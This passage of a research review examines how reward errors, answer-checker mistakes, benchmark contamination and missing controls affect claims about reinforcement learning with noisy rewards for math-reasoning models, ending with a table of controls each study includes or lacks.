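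Part of the disagreement may come from the answer checker. In 500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that their rule-based checker had rejected 52 correct answers, or 10.4%. Adding those 10.4 points to their score of 52.0% gives 62.4%, close to the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported.

A comparison between two trained policies can go wrong in the same way. If a corrected run taught Llama to present its answers in a form that is easier to parse, the parser would accept more of them, and measured accuracy would rise even if the mathematics had not improved. Counting the responses with no readable answer and rescoring the saved responses with a second parser would expose this.

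Some published gains disappear when models are evaluated in the same way. Open-RS is a family of small models trained with reinforcement learning, and its developers reported improvements of 10–15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored its three versions at 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they were trained from, and found no significant improvement. Other gains remained. For example, Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, 15 points above the higher of the two starting scores.

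### Tests newer than the model

If a model's pretraining data included the test questions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggest for Qwen models, reinforcement learning may make the model better at recalling the answers. The clean and corrected runs start with the same contamination, but one may start recalling the memorised answers sooner.

A test written after the model's training data was collected avoids the problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared gains over the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two years of the AIME competition. The model came out in 2024, before AIME 2025.

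| Trained version | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 2.0 | 2.0 |

They attribute the missing gains to overfitting to older benchmarks. That is plausible, but the 2025 questions were also harder for this model, which started at 8.7% on them and 20.7% on the earlier set. A 10-point gain is also only three questions. DeepScaleR, which started from a different model, gained about 8 points on each set.

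A test also stops being new once newer models are released. AIME 2025 took place before the Qwen3 models came out, so it is a weaker check for them than for Qwen2.5. GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021, predate every model El Mansouri and colleagues used. Freshly generated problems, such as Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, avoid this but test a much narrower skill.

Repeating the experiment on another model family also guards against treating a result from one model as general. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines several surprising claims, including that rewards need not be very accurate, and links the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task. If training with corrected rewards beats training with clean rewards only for Llama-3.2-1B, the finding is established only for that model until it is reproduced on others.

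### Errors in the clean rewards

A corrected run may also beat a "clean" run whose own rewards contain errors. Cai and colleagues' checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 responses, or 10.4%. Gupta and Joshi cite 10.4% as the false-negative rate (ρ−), but the rate among right responses must be higher. If the checker accepted 52% of the responses, as in the main evaluation, then 312 were right and ρ− was about 16.7%. On the same assumption, the language-model verifier accepted 168 of the 188 wrong responses, so its false-positive rate (ρ+) was closer to 89% than to 33.6%.

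In their experiments with deliberately flipped rewards, Cai and colleagues appear to take the clean rewards from the rule-based checker. The checker's own mistakes then affect both the clean and corrected runs, so comparing them is still fair, but neither shows what error-free rewards would achieve. A correction that used error rates from an independent audit might beat the clean run simply because it allows for the checker's mistakes.

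The RLHFlow runs of El Mansouri and colleagues used a separate reward model, so they do not share their mistakes with the clean runs from the planted-flip experiments. Three of the RLHFlow runs beat clean runs. In the most informative audit, people would look at responses on which RLHFlow and the answer key disagree and decide which was right, without knowing which verdict came from which source. Checking 200 such responses would estimate how often RLHFlow is right in these disagreements to within about 7 percentage points. If the answer key were usually right, better judgement by the reward model could hardly explain why those three runs did better.

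The test set needs the same audit, which is why Zhu and Kang tested their database models on corrected queries.

### Controls in the main experiments

The table lists the comparison run in each of the main experiments, the useful controls it had, and the most important ones still missing.

| Study | Comparison run | Controls included | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Clean rewards, with planted flips only | Several models and noise levels; clipping ablation | Repeated training; rescaled clean run; accuracy on training problems |
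| Cai and colleagues | Clean rewards, with planted flips only | Wrong rates; pass@8; AIME 2025; general tests | Clean and uncorrected runs with matching baseline and normalisation |
| Lv and colleagues | Clean rewards | Flips up to 50%; two model families | Stopping point chosen without the test set |
| Shao and colleagues | True answers | Several model families; AIME 2025; runs without clipping | Re-checked wrong keys; standard evaluation of the untrained model |
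| Zhu and Kang | Clean data | Re-checked keys; pass@k; human errors with five models | Stated number of training runs; unfiltered keys at the same settings |
| Egashira and colleagues | Perfect verifier | Random and systematic errors; two models | Errors from a real verifier |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Clean labels, film reviews only | DPO and PPO; five checkpoints | Spread between training runs; a test with room above the clean score |
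| Bukharin and colleagues | True reward, robots only | Ten seeds; three kinds of label noise | Error-free preference labels |
| Li and colleagues | Biased pairs removed, formatting test only | A flattery test with no planted bias | Repeated run without the biased pairs |
| Wei and colleagues | Clean rewards | Noise added to clean rewards; several algorithms | Repeated training; accuracy on training problems |
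| Ma and colleagues | Clean rewards | Noise added to clean rewards; five seeds; rival exploration methods | Reliable spread between seeds |
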